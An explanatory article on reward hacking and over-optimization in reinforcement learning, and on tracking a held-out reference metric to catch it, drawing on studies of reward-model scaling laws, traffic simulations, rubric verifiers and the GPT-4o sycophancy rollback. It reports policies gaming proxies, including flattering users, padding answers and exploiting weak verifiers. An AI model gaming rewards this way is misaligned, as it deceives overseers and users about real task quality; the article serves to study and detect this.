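# Monitoring the true objective during reinforcement learning and model selection to catch over-optimization of a proxy

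## Proxy rewards, true objectives and the idea of watching both

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts it to do more of what scored well. Engineers have trained game-playing agents, traffic controllers and language models such as ChatGPT this way. The score usually measures something that is easier to compute than what the engineers want and tends to go along with it. A program that becomes very good at earning the score can therefore become worse at its job. One proposed defence is to measure how well the program does its job, or the closest practical substitute, throughout training and again when choosing which version to keep.

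### The training loop

RL researchers call the program being trained the policy, because it amounts to a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, illustrates the training loop with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. At first its policy is close to random, so the heater goes on and off and the temperature swings wildly. Heating a cold room earns more reward than heating a warm one, and the updates make higher-scoring choices more likely. After many rounds, the thermostat controls the heater well. But the updates depend only on the reward, so if the thermometer hung next to the radiator, the same loop would just as efficiently train the thermostat to keep that corner at 70°F instead of the whole room.

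With a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the reward is usually one number per response. That number often comes from a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that this avoids having to ask a human about every output. In mathematics and coding, the number more often comes from a verifier, a program, test suite or model that judges whether an output is correct. Some verifiers are language models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a language model go through a checklist for each medical or scientific question and mark each criterion as met or unmet. The reward was the weighted share of favourable marks, a number between 0 and 1.

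Training changes a policy gradually, and a checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one point during the run. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose instead of letting the algorithm learn them, such as the size of the network or the size of each update. A team that tries several hyperparameter settings ends up with many more checkpoints than it can use, so it has to choose among them.

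It also helps to know how far a policy has travelled from where it started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the initial policy gives response y to some prompt, and π(y) for the probability under the current policy. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" and "no", and training moves the policy from 50/50 to 90/10. The KL divergence is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If the policy had not moved, it would be zero.

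Many language-model runs subtract a penalty, β · KL, from the reward, where the hyperparameter β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy near its starting point. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that point, but not whether it moved in a good direction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that a policy can drift in ways that don't affect the reward, and that a very small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

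### Why designers train on a proxy

The true objective is what the designers want from the policy, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes in its place. The most obvious reason to use a proxy is that training needs a score for every output and human judgment is slow and expensive. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that human preferences are noisy and hard to observe even for those willing to pay. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, stress that real tasks have many aims, which often conflict. In their everyday example, the designers of a recommender system may want users to be better off, but well-being is hard to measure, so engineers count clicks and minutes watched.

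A simulated highway built by the same researchers shows how a reasonable-looking proxy goes wrong. Cars from an on-ramp have to merge onto a busy straight road. A pre-programmed model of human driving controls most of the cars, while the RL policy controls some of the merging ones. The policy observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars just ahead and behind, then sets the controlled car's acceleration. The true objective is a short average commute without much acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with average velocity, which seems equivalent.

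Small policies learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger policies learned to stop the merging car on the ramp, an abrupt switch that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Average velocity rose because the cars on the straight road, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to brake for merging cars. But the average commute became longer because the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

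An invented example shows how average velocity and average commute time can rise together. Suppose twenty cars each have one kilometre to travel. If the merge goes ahead and every car travels at 25 metres per second, the average velocity is 25 and each trip takes 40 seconds. If one car stops on the ramp and the other nineteen travel at 30, the average velocity rises to 28.5. Those nineteen trips take about 33 seconds each, but the stopped car is still waiting when the simulation ends after ten minutes. If its trip is counted as 600 seconds, the average commute rises to about 62 seconds. Both averages rise because the stopped car's velocity can't fall below zero, while its commute time keeps growing as long as it waits.

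Pan and colleagues call using velocity in place of commute time an ontological error, meaning that the proxy captures the right concept with the wrong quantity. A designer can also choose the right quantities but weight them badly, for example by giving too little weight to acceleration, and hence to emissions. The measurement may also be too narrow in scope. A city that monitors only its highways, for example, may push congestion onto local streets.

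Wang and colleagues put the general problem in symbols. Let r\*(x, y) be the true value of output y for input x, and r̃(x, y) its proxy reward. They define the proxy gap as

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

If the proxy differed from the true objective by the same amount for every output, it would do no harm, because it would still rank outputs correctly. Problems arise when the proxy ranks outputs differently from the true objective, or when it doesn't distinguish good outputs from bad ones. A flawed checker may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score, and if the fabricated proof is easier to produce, the reward does nothing to steer training toward the valid one.

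A verifier's reward can also diverge from the true objective, even in subjects with right answers. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) presents a test environment in which the proxy reward is whether a solution passes the tests and the true reward is whether it is mathematically correct. The two can differ, and researchers can observe both. This is unusual because, outside purpose-built settings, true rewards are often impractical or impossible to compute.

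Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high proxy reward without achieving the true objective, as in the example of the stopped car. Over-optimization means optimizing a proxy during training past the point where the true objective stops improving and begins to fall. Both ideas come from Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the adage a more precise reading, in which a proxy correlates with the true objective over some range of policies without being robustly aligned with it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies*, similarly define reward hacking as a correlation that holds for the behaviour of a base policy and breaks down under optimization. On either account, a designer who finds before training that the proxy tracks the true objective has shown this only for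 the policies that exist at that point, and training may produce quite different ones.

### Why fresh data does not help

Over-optimization is easy to confuse with overfitting, a more familiar machine learning problem. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples instead of learning a pattern that carries over to new ones. As training continues, its accuracy rises on the training examples but falls on held-out ones. Both figures measure the same task, so the standard check is simply to test the model on held-out data.

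That check fails in the highway example. If the policy that stops the merging car is tested in a hundred new simulations with fresh traffic, average velocity will be high in most of them. The policy generalizes well because it has learned a dependable way to raise average velocity. The mistake was rewarding average velocity. Lambert makes the same point about language models in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a 2026 lecture, where he says that the reward model's scores also go up on validation data. He describes over-optimization as a problem of measurement rather than of generalization.

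The two problems can occur together, because a reward model is a trained network and can overfit the human choices it learned from. Lambert's textbook describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic split a set of preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. They ran RL against one model and scored the resulting policies with both. The second model can expose mistakes specific to one half of the data, but it is much less useful for catching mistakes common to both. If the people who supplied the choices liked long answers too much, both models will probably reward length, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that the longer answers are better.

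### Four uses of a measurement

Designers therefore need a measurement that is closer to the true objective than the proxy is, and how they use it matters. They can train on it, so that every update pushes the policy toward higher values. They can monitor with it, recording its value at intervals while training on something else. They can select by it, keeping the checkpoint, hyperparameter setting or run that scores best. They can also report it as the final result, after they have made all their choices.

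Mahmoud and colleagues used separate models for training and monitoring. A single language model acted as verifier and supplied the reward. Every 25 training iterations, a panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the policy's answers against the same checklists, and these grades never entered the reward. Lambert gives Olmo 3, an open language model, as an example of model selection. Its developers released a checkpoint with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning rather than the ones that did best on chat benchmarks judged by a language model.

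These uses put very different amounts of optimization pressure on a measurement. Training pushes the policy toward whatever raises the score, including behavior that nobody foresaw. Selection can only choose among existing candidates, but a large enough pool will contain some that score well by luck or through a flaw in the measurement. Monitoring exerts no pressure until somebody acts on the results, and a final report exerts none unless somebody then changes the policy because of it.

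An Alignment Forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, illustrates the difference between selection and training with a search for a French speaker. Asking passers-by to translate a phrase works well, because the first to succeed is somebody who speaks French. Suppose the searcher instead puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person on the next street corner who can say a particular French sentence. Whoever walks past gets the translation from ChatGPT and collects the money. The test is much the same, but people who know the question and the prize in advance can prepare for it, so passing no longer indicates that they speak French.

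Developers can guard against over-optimization by choosing a second measurement, the reference metric, that is closer to the true objective than the proxy reward is, and keeping it out of training. They record both at regular checkpoints and investigate if the proxy keeps rising while the reference metric stalls or falls by more than a rule fixed in advance allows. They also use the reference metric, not the proxy, to choose between checkpoints, hyperparameter settings or runs. They then report the result on evaluation data that they didn't use for any of those choices.

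Withholding a good measurement from training can mean giving up an improvement to the policy. A reply to the Alignment Forum post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others when held back, and that what designers leave out of training determines what they can still measure afterwards. In practice, the reference metric also has to cover whatever goes wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that endorsed nearly anything a user told it, and withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's account of OpenAI's review, a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the main rewards. OpenAI's offline benchmarks looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Expert testers said the model "felt off", but no evaluation tracked flattery.

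### Judging an alarm

An alarm can fail by staying silent when the policy is over-optimized, or by going off when it isn't. Suppose a team saves 100 checkpoints and later finds out which were over-optimized through an expensive examination. The counts below are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimized | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Healthy | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

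Recall is the share of over-optimized checkpoints that set off the alarm (8 of 10, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of healthy checkpoints that set it off (9 of 90, or 10%). Precision is the share of alarms that were correct (8 of 17, or about 47%). A more sensitive rule would generally raise both recall and the false-positive rate. Researchers who want a single figure often use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is about 0.59 here.

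An alarm with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate is wrong more than half the times it goes off here, because healthy checkpoints are nine times as common as over-optimized ones and flagging even a small fraction of them produces many false alarms. If half of the 100 checkpoints had been over-optimized, the same alarm would have gone off correctly 40 times and wrongly 5 times, for a precision of 89%. Precision therefore depends on how common over-optimization is, and a figure from one set of runs may not hold for another.

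Published error rates also need some care, because a false-positive rate can be a share of all judgments or of the healthy cases only. Mahmoud and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a verifier of medical answers. This is a share of all judgments, since it adds up to 100% with the false-negative rate of 6.8% and the 82.9% agreement with the panel. The table above uses the healthy cases only. As a share of all judgments, the invented alarm's false-positive rate would be 9%. The difference is small here because most of the checkpoints are healthy, but if 50 out of 100 were healthy, the same alarm would have a rate of 5% of all judgments and 10% of healthy cases.

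## Why the proxy's own curve does not show the damage

An RL algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the proxy reward, so if the algorithm works, the proxy curve rises whether the policy is getting better at the intended task or has found a way to earn reward without doing it. A team that watches only this curve therefore learns only that its optimizer works. The reason to add a second measurement is evidence that the true objective sometimes falls while the proxy rises, and that the proxy curve doesn't show when this happens.

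### A fall that people judged

Some of the early evidence came from human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO, a common RL algorithm, and a reward model built from hired labelers' choices. To test how far they could optimize against the reward model, they trained a range of policies against an early version of it, keeping some close to the starting point and letting others move far from it. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

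Light optimization against the reward model produced better summaries. With more optimization, labelers' preference for the summaries fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores tended to go with worse summaries. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern with ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts word overlap with a reference summary, but quality peaked sooner and at a lower level.

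Every point on a curve like this requires a new round of human comparisons. Gao and colleagues say this is why researchers had often observed the effect but not carefully measured it.

### A model in place of the judges

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by replacing the people with a model. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for its instruction-following model InstructGPT, called it the gold reward model, and defined its score as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each proxy therefore approximated the gold model as an ordinary reward model approximates human labelers, except that a gold score costs almost nothing to obtain.

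They then optimized against each proxy using RL with PPO and, separately, best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, generates n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means more optimization. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

With both methods, the average gold score over many prompts rose and then fell while the average proxy score kept rising. Scores on single prompts are much more erratic. For example, one prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one a small proxy scored highest was a sponge. Of 100, it was a tornado, which had almost four times the sponge's proxy score and a negative gold score. Of 30,000, it was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.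 Somebody reading a handful of outputs would have had trouble seeing any trend. The pothole's gold score also shows that the gold model, a neural network standing in for the true objective, can give odd scores itself.

### The fitted laws

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas described the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let the initial policy's average score be zero. Then

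best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and from one proxy to another. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs and β how strongly the curve bends downward. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β. The researchers chose this form using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, so it successfully predicted the later results. The RL formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The researchers tried alternatives without that defect, but those fitted or extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

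To find the peak of the RL curve, differentiate it:

R′(d) = α − β log d − β.

Setting this to zero gives log d\* = α/β − 1, so

d\* = exp(α/β − 1).

At that point α − β log d\* equals β, so the peak's height is βd\*. The gold score returns to zero when log d = α/β, where d is always e (about 2.7) times d\*.

The table below uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.3. The proxy column is an invented straight line, which is reasonable because the proxy scores in the experiments eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

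| d | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 5.0 | 2.59 |
| 10.3 (peak) | 106 | 10.3 | 3.09 |
| 15 | 225 | 15.0 | 2.81 |
| 20 | 400 | 20.0 | 2.03 |
| 28 | 784 | 28.0 | 0.01 |

Between d = 10.3, where the gold score peaks, and d = 20, the proxy score nearly doubles while the gold score falls by a third. Near d = 28, the proxy score is the highest in the table, but the policy is no better than it was before training. The proxy column has no kink at 10.3 or anywhere else. The real proxy curves were not as straight, and Gao and colleagues couldn't find a formula that fitted them well, let alone one that could be used to locate the gold score's peak.

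The gold curve is also fairly flat around its peak. By d = 15 it has fallen only 9% from that peak, so even a team with a good second measurement may notice the decline late. In the RL runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the fitted law holds that far, a run that peaks at step 1,000 will, by about step 2,700, have lost everything it gained.

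### Noise and unfamiliar territory

Two effects can make the proxy score diverge from the true score, but only one of them lowers the true score. Gao and colleagues name both using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects.

Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true value X plus some independent error Z. The outputs with the highest proxy scores will be partly good and partly lucky. If both X and Z average zero, then the expected true value of an output with proxy score x is

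E[X | X + Z = x] = x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the errors vary as much as true quality does, the fraction is one half. An output that scores 4 is then worth 2 on average, and an output that scores 8 is worth 4. The proxy overstates the second output by more, but the second output is still better. The formula is exact when X and Z are both normally distributed, and approximately right when X is normal and the errors stay within a narrow range. Under these assumptions, the gold score could never fall as the proxy score rose. It did fall in the experiments, so either the errors did not fit these assumptions or something besides noise contributed to the fall.

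Extremal Goodhart is one likely explanation. Optimization pushes the policy towards outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, and what the reward model learned may not hold there. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may have learned that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding words well after they stop helping. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar bias towards length in their reward model. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the researchers' larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned this and kept apologizing until the training run collapsed.

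Gao and colleagues attribute the β term in their laws mostly to extremal Goodhart, and the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart. This is an interpretation of the fitted curves, since they didn't measure the two effects separately.

If noise is the only problem, the last checkpoint is the best one, and stopping early loses real improvement, even though the proxy increasingly overstates the policy's quality. If the policy has left the region where the proxy was accurate, some earlier checkpoint may be better than the last, and a reference metric can be used to find it. Both effects widen the gap between the two curves, so a widening gap is weak evidence of harm. A fall in the reference metric is much stronger evidence.

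### Why the climb turns

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al.) explains the fall geometrically, for environments with a finite number of states and actions. It represents each policy as a point in a high-dimensional space, whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never chooses at random.

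A reward function assigns a number to every action in every state. A policy's expected reward is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by how frequently the policy takes that action in that state. In the picture, a reward function is a direction, and a policy has a higher expected reward the further it lies in that direction. The proxy and the true objective are two directions with some angle between them.

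Training on the proxy roughly follows the path of steepest ascent. Inside the solid, the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction, and the true reward also rises as long as the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90°. When the path reaches a face, it can't continue straight because no policy exists on the other side, so it turns and follows the face in the direction that still raises the proxy fastest. Moving in that new direction may lower the true reward.

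A walk across a field works the same way if the proxy is how far north the walker gets and the true objective is how far the walker gets in a direction 60° east of north. Walking 100 metres north adds 100 metres to the proxy and 50 to the true objective. The walker then meets a wall and follows it northwest. Every 100 metres along the wall adds 71 metres to the proxy and subtracts 26 from the true objective. If the true objective had pointed only 30° east of north, the same 100 metres would have added 26 metres to it.

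The proxy's curve does bend at the wall, because the walker now gains only 71 metres for every 100 walked. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's rate of gain never increases on a path of steepest ascent, so slowdowns like this are normal. But the bend is identical in both versions of the walk, even though the true objective falls in one and rises in the other. The walker would need to know the angle to tell them apart. The researchers base a stopping rule on the slowdown, but it requires an upper limit on that angle, which a team has to get from a source other than the proxy's curve.

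A long training path meets many faces, and the true reward can start falling each time the path turns at one. Later turns are riskier because the faces met later tend to be closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction. When the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small, fewer faces can make the true reward fall.

### How common the fall is

Karwowski and colleagues also found that in 19.3% of their experiments, fully optimizing a proxy produced a lower true reward than optimizing it at some lighter setting. They used small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and randomly generated worlds of up to 512 states. In each environment, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random and blended them in different proportions to make ten proxies, some closer to the true reward than others. They then optimized each proxy with increasing force.

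So the fall is common but far from universal. The figure counts any drop, however small, and it applies to random blends of random rewards, which aren't much like the proxies that engineers write, so it doesn't estimate the chance that a given language-model run will go wrong.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that, like best-of-n, select among a model's outputs. With these methods, the true reward can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions. If it declines from the start, the best policy is the one the team had before optimizing.

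Pan and colleagues designed nine proxies by hand to resemble plausible mistakes in traffic control, a pandemic simulator, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and trained policies of increasing size on them. For five of the proxies, true reward fell as the policies grew. Three of these were in traffic: the velocity proxy on the merging highway, a version that measured velocity only near the merge, and one that penalized lane changes too little. The fourth was a pandemic proxy that left out political cost. Larger policies tightened social-distancing rules earlier than smaller ones, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low but imposed rules while the public could see few signs of infection. The fifth proxy was a diabetic patient's health risk, while the true objective was the expected cost of treatment. Larger policies reduced the risk by giving more insulin, and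 the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented.

The count of five may be too low. In the Atari game, one proxy penalized jerky movement too little. Pan and colleagues list it as harmless, apparently because they based the list on the effect of policy size, but when they trained for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

The researchers tested whether damage occurs only where the proxy was a poor match for the true objective to begin with. They ran policies for 30 episodes each and calculated the correlation between the two rewards, once very early in training and once at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually lower at the later checkpoint but remained clearly positive in most cases, including some where the true reward fell. The only negative correlation came from the highway velocity proxy.

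A positive correlation of this kind offers limited reassurance because it compares good and bad episodes of a single policy, which further training will replace. On a day when traffic flows well, velocity is high and commutes are short, whatever the policy.

### Trying to predict the peak

A team could skip the second measurement if it knew how far from the initial policy the peak would come, but it can't assume that a distance found in one setup will hold in another. Gao and colleagues did find that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But the curve also depends on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it, and RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

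Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of the amount of data more closely. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each proxy. This peak grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) rises by only about 40%. The exact form is uncertain, since plain log M fit almost as well for the smallest proxy. In their theoretical model, the safe KL divergence grows with log M, which would help a team decide how much further it can optimize after collecting more data. The formula doesn't give a starting value, because it also depends on how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others.

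Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, also forecast the gain, using human ratings collected before any optimization. Their formula, A√KL + B·KL, has the same form as the best-of-n law above, with B in place of −β. A measures how closely the proxy and the human ratings move together. B corrects for how that relation changes as optimization shifts weight towards high-scoring items, and a negative B means the gain is starting to level off. They estimated both from 30% of the rated items in each dataset and tested the forecast on the rest. Across summaries, machine translations and stories, the two terms predicted the human gain better than the A term alone.

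This result is useful and based on real human ratings, but it covers only very gentle optimization. The forecasts stop at a KL divergence of 0.10, and choosing the better of two responses already gives a divergence of 0.19. Choi and colleagues say explicitly that a negative B doesn't predict an eventual fall. When they trained a model and scored it with a separate reward model, the gain was about half what their idealized optimization would give at the same KL divergence.

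Testing proxies for accuracy and using only the accurate ones may not be enough. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, using a larger judge of 32 billion parameters as the gold standard. At every size tested, judges that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, story-writing policies reached a higher peak when trained against the less accurate, immediate judges. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so written reasoning may not explain the difference.

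The researchers rated policies on the Elo scale, which chess players use to turn wins and losses into a single number. In one run, a policy trained with a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters climbed to a gold rating of 803, then dropped to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with a version of the judge that had received no special training was rated higher, at 542.

### Ground truth that is not another model

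Much of this evidence, including the laws of Gao and colleagues, treats a learned gold model as the truth. This makes it easy to collect many measurements, but the proxy and the gold model may share blind spots, in which case the experiment will understate the damage. The gold model may also be wrong about what people want, a further source of over-optimization that Gao and colleagues say their setup doesn't capture. In the story-writing experiments, the gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people wrote those stories, and nobody knows how well it judged the strange stories that an over-optimized policy writes. *RePO* (2025) fits the same kind of curve to win rates, but GPT-4 picks the winners, so it has the same weakness.

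Tasks with right and wrong answers avoid the problem. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a language model that learned legal reasoning by RL. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% (42 correct) to 33% (28 correct). Three checkpoints and 84 questions are limited evidence, but the result of the full run is stronger. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The three checkpoints show no early improvement in accuracy, so it seems more likely that accuracy declined from the start than that it rose and then fell.

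*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the more familiar pattern, in which the proxy keeps rising after true performance starts to fall. A policy trained on medical questions, with a checklist as the proxy reward, improved for about 240 steps on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of medical questions. Its score there peaked at 31.2% and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. In a parallel experiment with science questions, the score on a separate set fell 22 points from its peak.

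Even a reliable measure of the true objective may not fall when a policy over-optimizes the proxy. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on a visual reward model and checked them against the simulator's state, which doesn't depend on the reward model. Overall task success rose during training, but so did one kind of failure. A team that tracked only the reward and the success rate would have seen both rise and concluded that all was well.

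## Choosing a reference metric and checking that it works

A reference metric can catch over-optimization only if it falls when the true objective does. Designers usually choose among human ratings, a stronger reward model, a panel of stronger verifiers, tests that the policy never trains on, and outcomes after deployment. Each has weaknesses, and even a well-regarded metric can be wrong, so a team should test its choice before relying on it.

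### The candidates

Most importantly, the reference metric should closely track the true objective. It should also be independent of the proxy reward, meaning that the two don't make the same mistakes. The metric's cost and delay determine how many checkpoints a team can measure and how soon it finds out about a problem. Finally, the model must not be trained on the metric, either through the reward or through a leaked copy of the tests.

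| Candidate | Closeness to the true objective | Independence from the proxy's errors | Cost and delay | How training could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | High if raters can check the work | Low if the reward model learned from similar raters | Expensive and slow | The ratings become training data |
| Stronger reward model | Limited by the choices it learned from | Low if it shares the proxy's data | Cheap and fast | The team adds its score to the reward |
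| Panel of stronger verifiers | Limited by the instructions or checklist | Better if the models come from different developers | Moderate cost, fairly fast | The team uses a panel member as the training verifier |
| Hidden tests | High for whatever the tests check | High if somebody wrote them separately | Expensive to write, cheap and fast to run | The tests or solutions leak into training data |
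| Outcomes in use | Potentially the highest | High, unless the outcome is itself a proxy | Expensive and very slow | The team trains the next version on them |

Human ratings used as the reference metric may repeat the errors of a reward model that learned from similar raters. Wang and colleagues point out that optimization amplifies features that reliably won human approval in the training data, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting. Specialists with time to check each claim are more independent but cost more. If the reward comes from an AI judge, a larger model from the same family may miss many of the same errors.

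Tests suit coding and mathematics because they run quickly and don't depend on taste. But many check only the final answer, so even a hidden test may pass a correct guess backed by made-up reasoning.

Outcomes from real use, such as whether a software bug stayed fixed, can come closest to what designers want. But they arrive after release, too late to stop a training run, and other things may have changed by then. The easiest outcomes to collect are often poor substitutes, as with the thumbs-up ratings used in the GPT-4o update.

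A reference metric only needs to cover a sample, which limits its cost. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the policy answered each of 12,519 training questions 16 times per pass over five passes, so the training verifier graded about a million answers. The panel of three frontier models graded answers to 300 test questions at each checkpoint. Over 19 checkpoints, the three models made about 17,000 gradings in total, less than 2% of the verifier's number.

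### How much a stronger verifier helps

Mahmoud and colleagues used this panel to compare a weak training verifier with a strong one. They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four times, using each verifier once on medical questions and once on science questions. All other training settings were the same.

The verifiers were chosen by having several candidates grade answers to 1,000 questions in each field and comparing their verdicts with the panel's majority vote. GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model, agreed on 92% in both fields but costs substantially more to run, which is partly why weak verifiers remain common.

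With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose much less and then levelled off. The researchers wanted to know how much of what the policy had just learned was real, so they defined an exploitation rate. Each criterion on a question's checklist has a weight w. Let N be 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion at this checkpoint but didn't at the previous one, and 0 otherwise. Let J be 1 if all three panel members reject it, and 0 otherwise. Then

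exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N,

where both sums run over every criterion of every test question. Suppose the verifier has started to credit four criteria, with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1. If the whole panel rejects the criterion with weight 3 and one of those with weight 1, the exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40%. A criterion doesn't count as wrongly credited if even one panel member accepts it, so the rate is a cautious estimate of how often the panel would object.

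With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine, so the problem wasn't specific to a small model. With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

A rise in the rate is better evidence of exploitation than its level, because a verifier that makes random mistakes will also have a rate above zero. On medical questions, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 3.2%. If the panel accepted 30% of criteria, for example, the verifier would credit 31.6%, and about 15% of those credits would be mistakes even if the policy had learned nothing about the verifier's weaknesses. Much of the strong verifier's 15–28% could therefore be ordinary error.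 For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives about 31%, well short of 65%.

A rising rate can also mean that real improvements have stopped while mistaken credits continue at the same pace. In that case, the policy may not be getting worse, but further training does little good.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The one trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

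### Checking the panel itself

The researchers also checked the panel against verdicts from medical and science experts, about 3,200 in each field, on whether answers met particular criteria. They measured each model's agreement with the experts using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet" so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. Panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and about 75 in science.

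The panel was no closer to the experts than the strong verifier it was checking. A score of 80 is also roughly how well human experts agree with one another on similar tasks, so these labels may be too noisy to separate good graders. When the panel and the strong verifier disagree, the comparison with the experts doesn't show which is right. The evidence against the weak verifier is firmer because that verifier matched the experts less well and because the HealthBench score fell. However, the experts had judged answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so nobody tested the panel against people on the unusual answers that RL produces.

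The checklist was a bigger problem than the strong verifier's mistakes. The three panel models compared answers from before and after training, with and without the checklist. For the medical policy trained with the strong verifier, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the checklist. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

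One likely reason is that about 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving out something undesirable. A policy can satisfy most criteria of the first kind by adding material, even if some of it is wrong.

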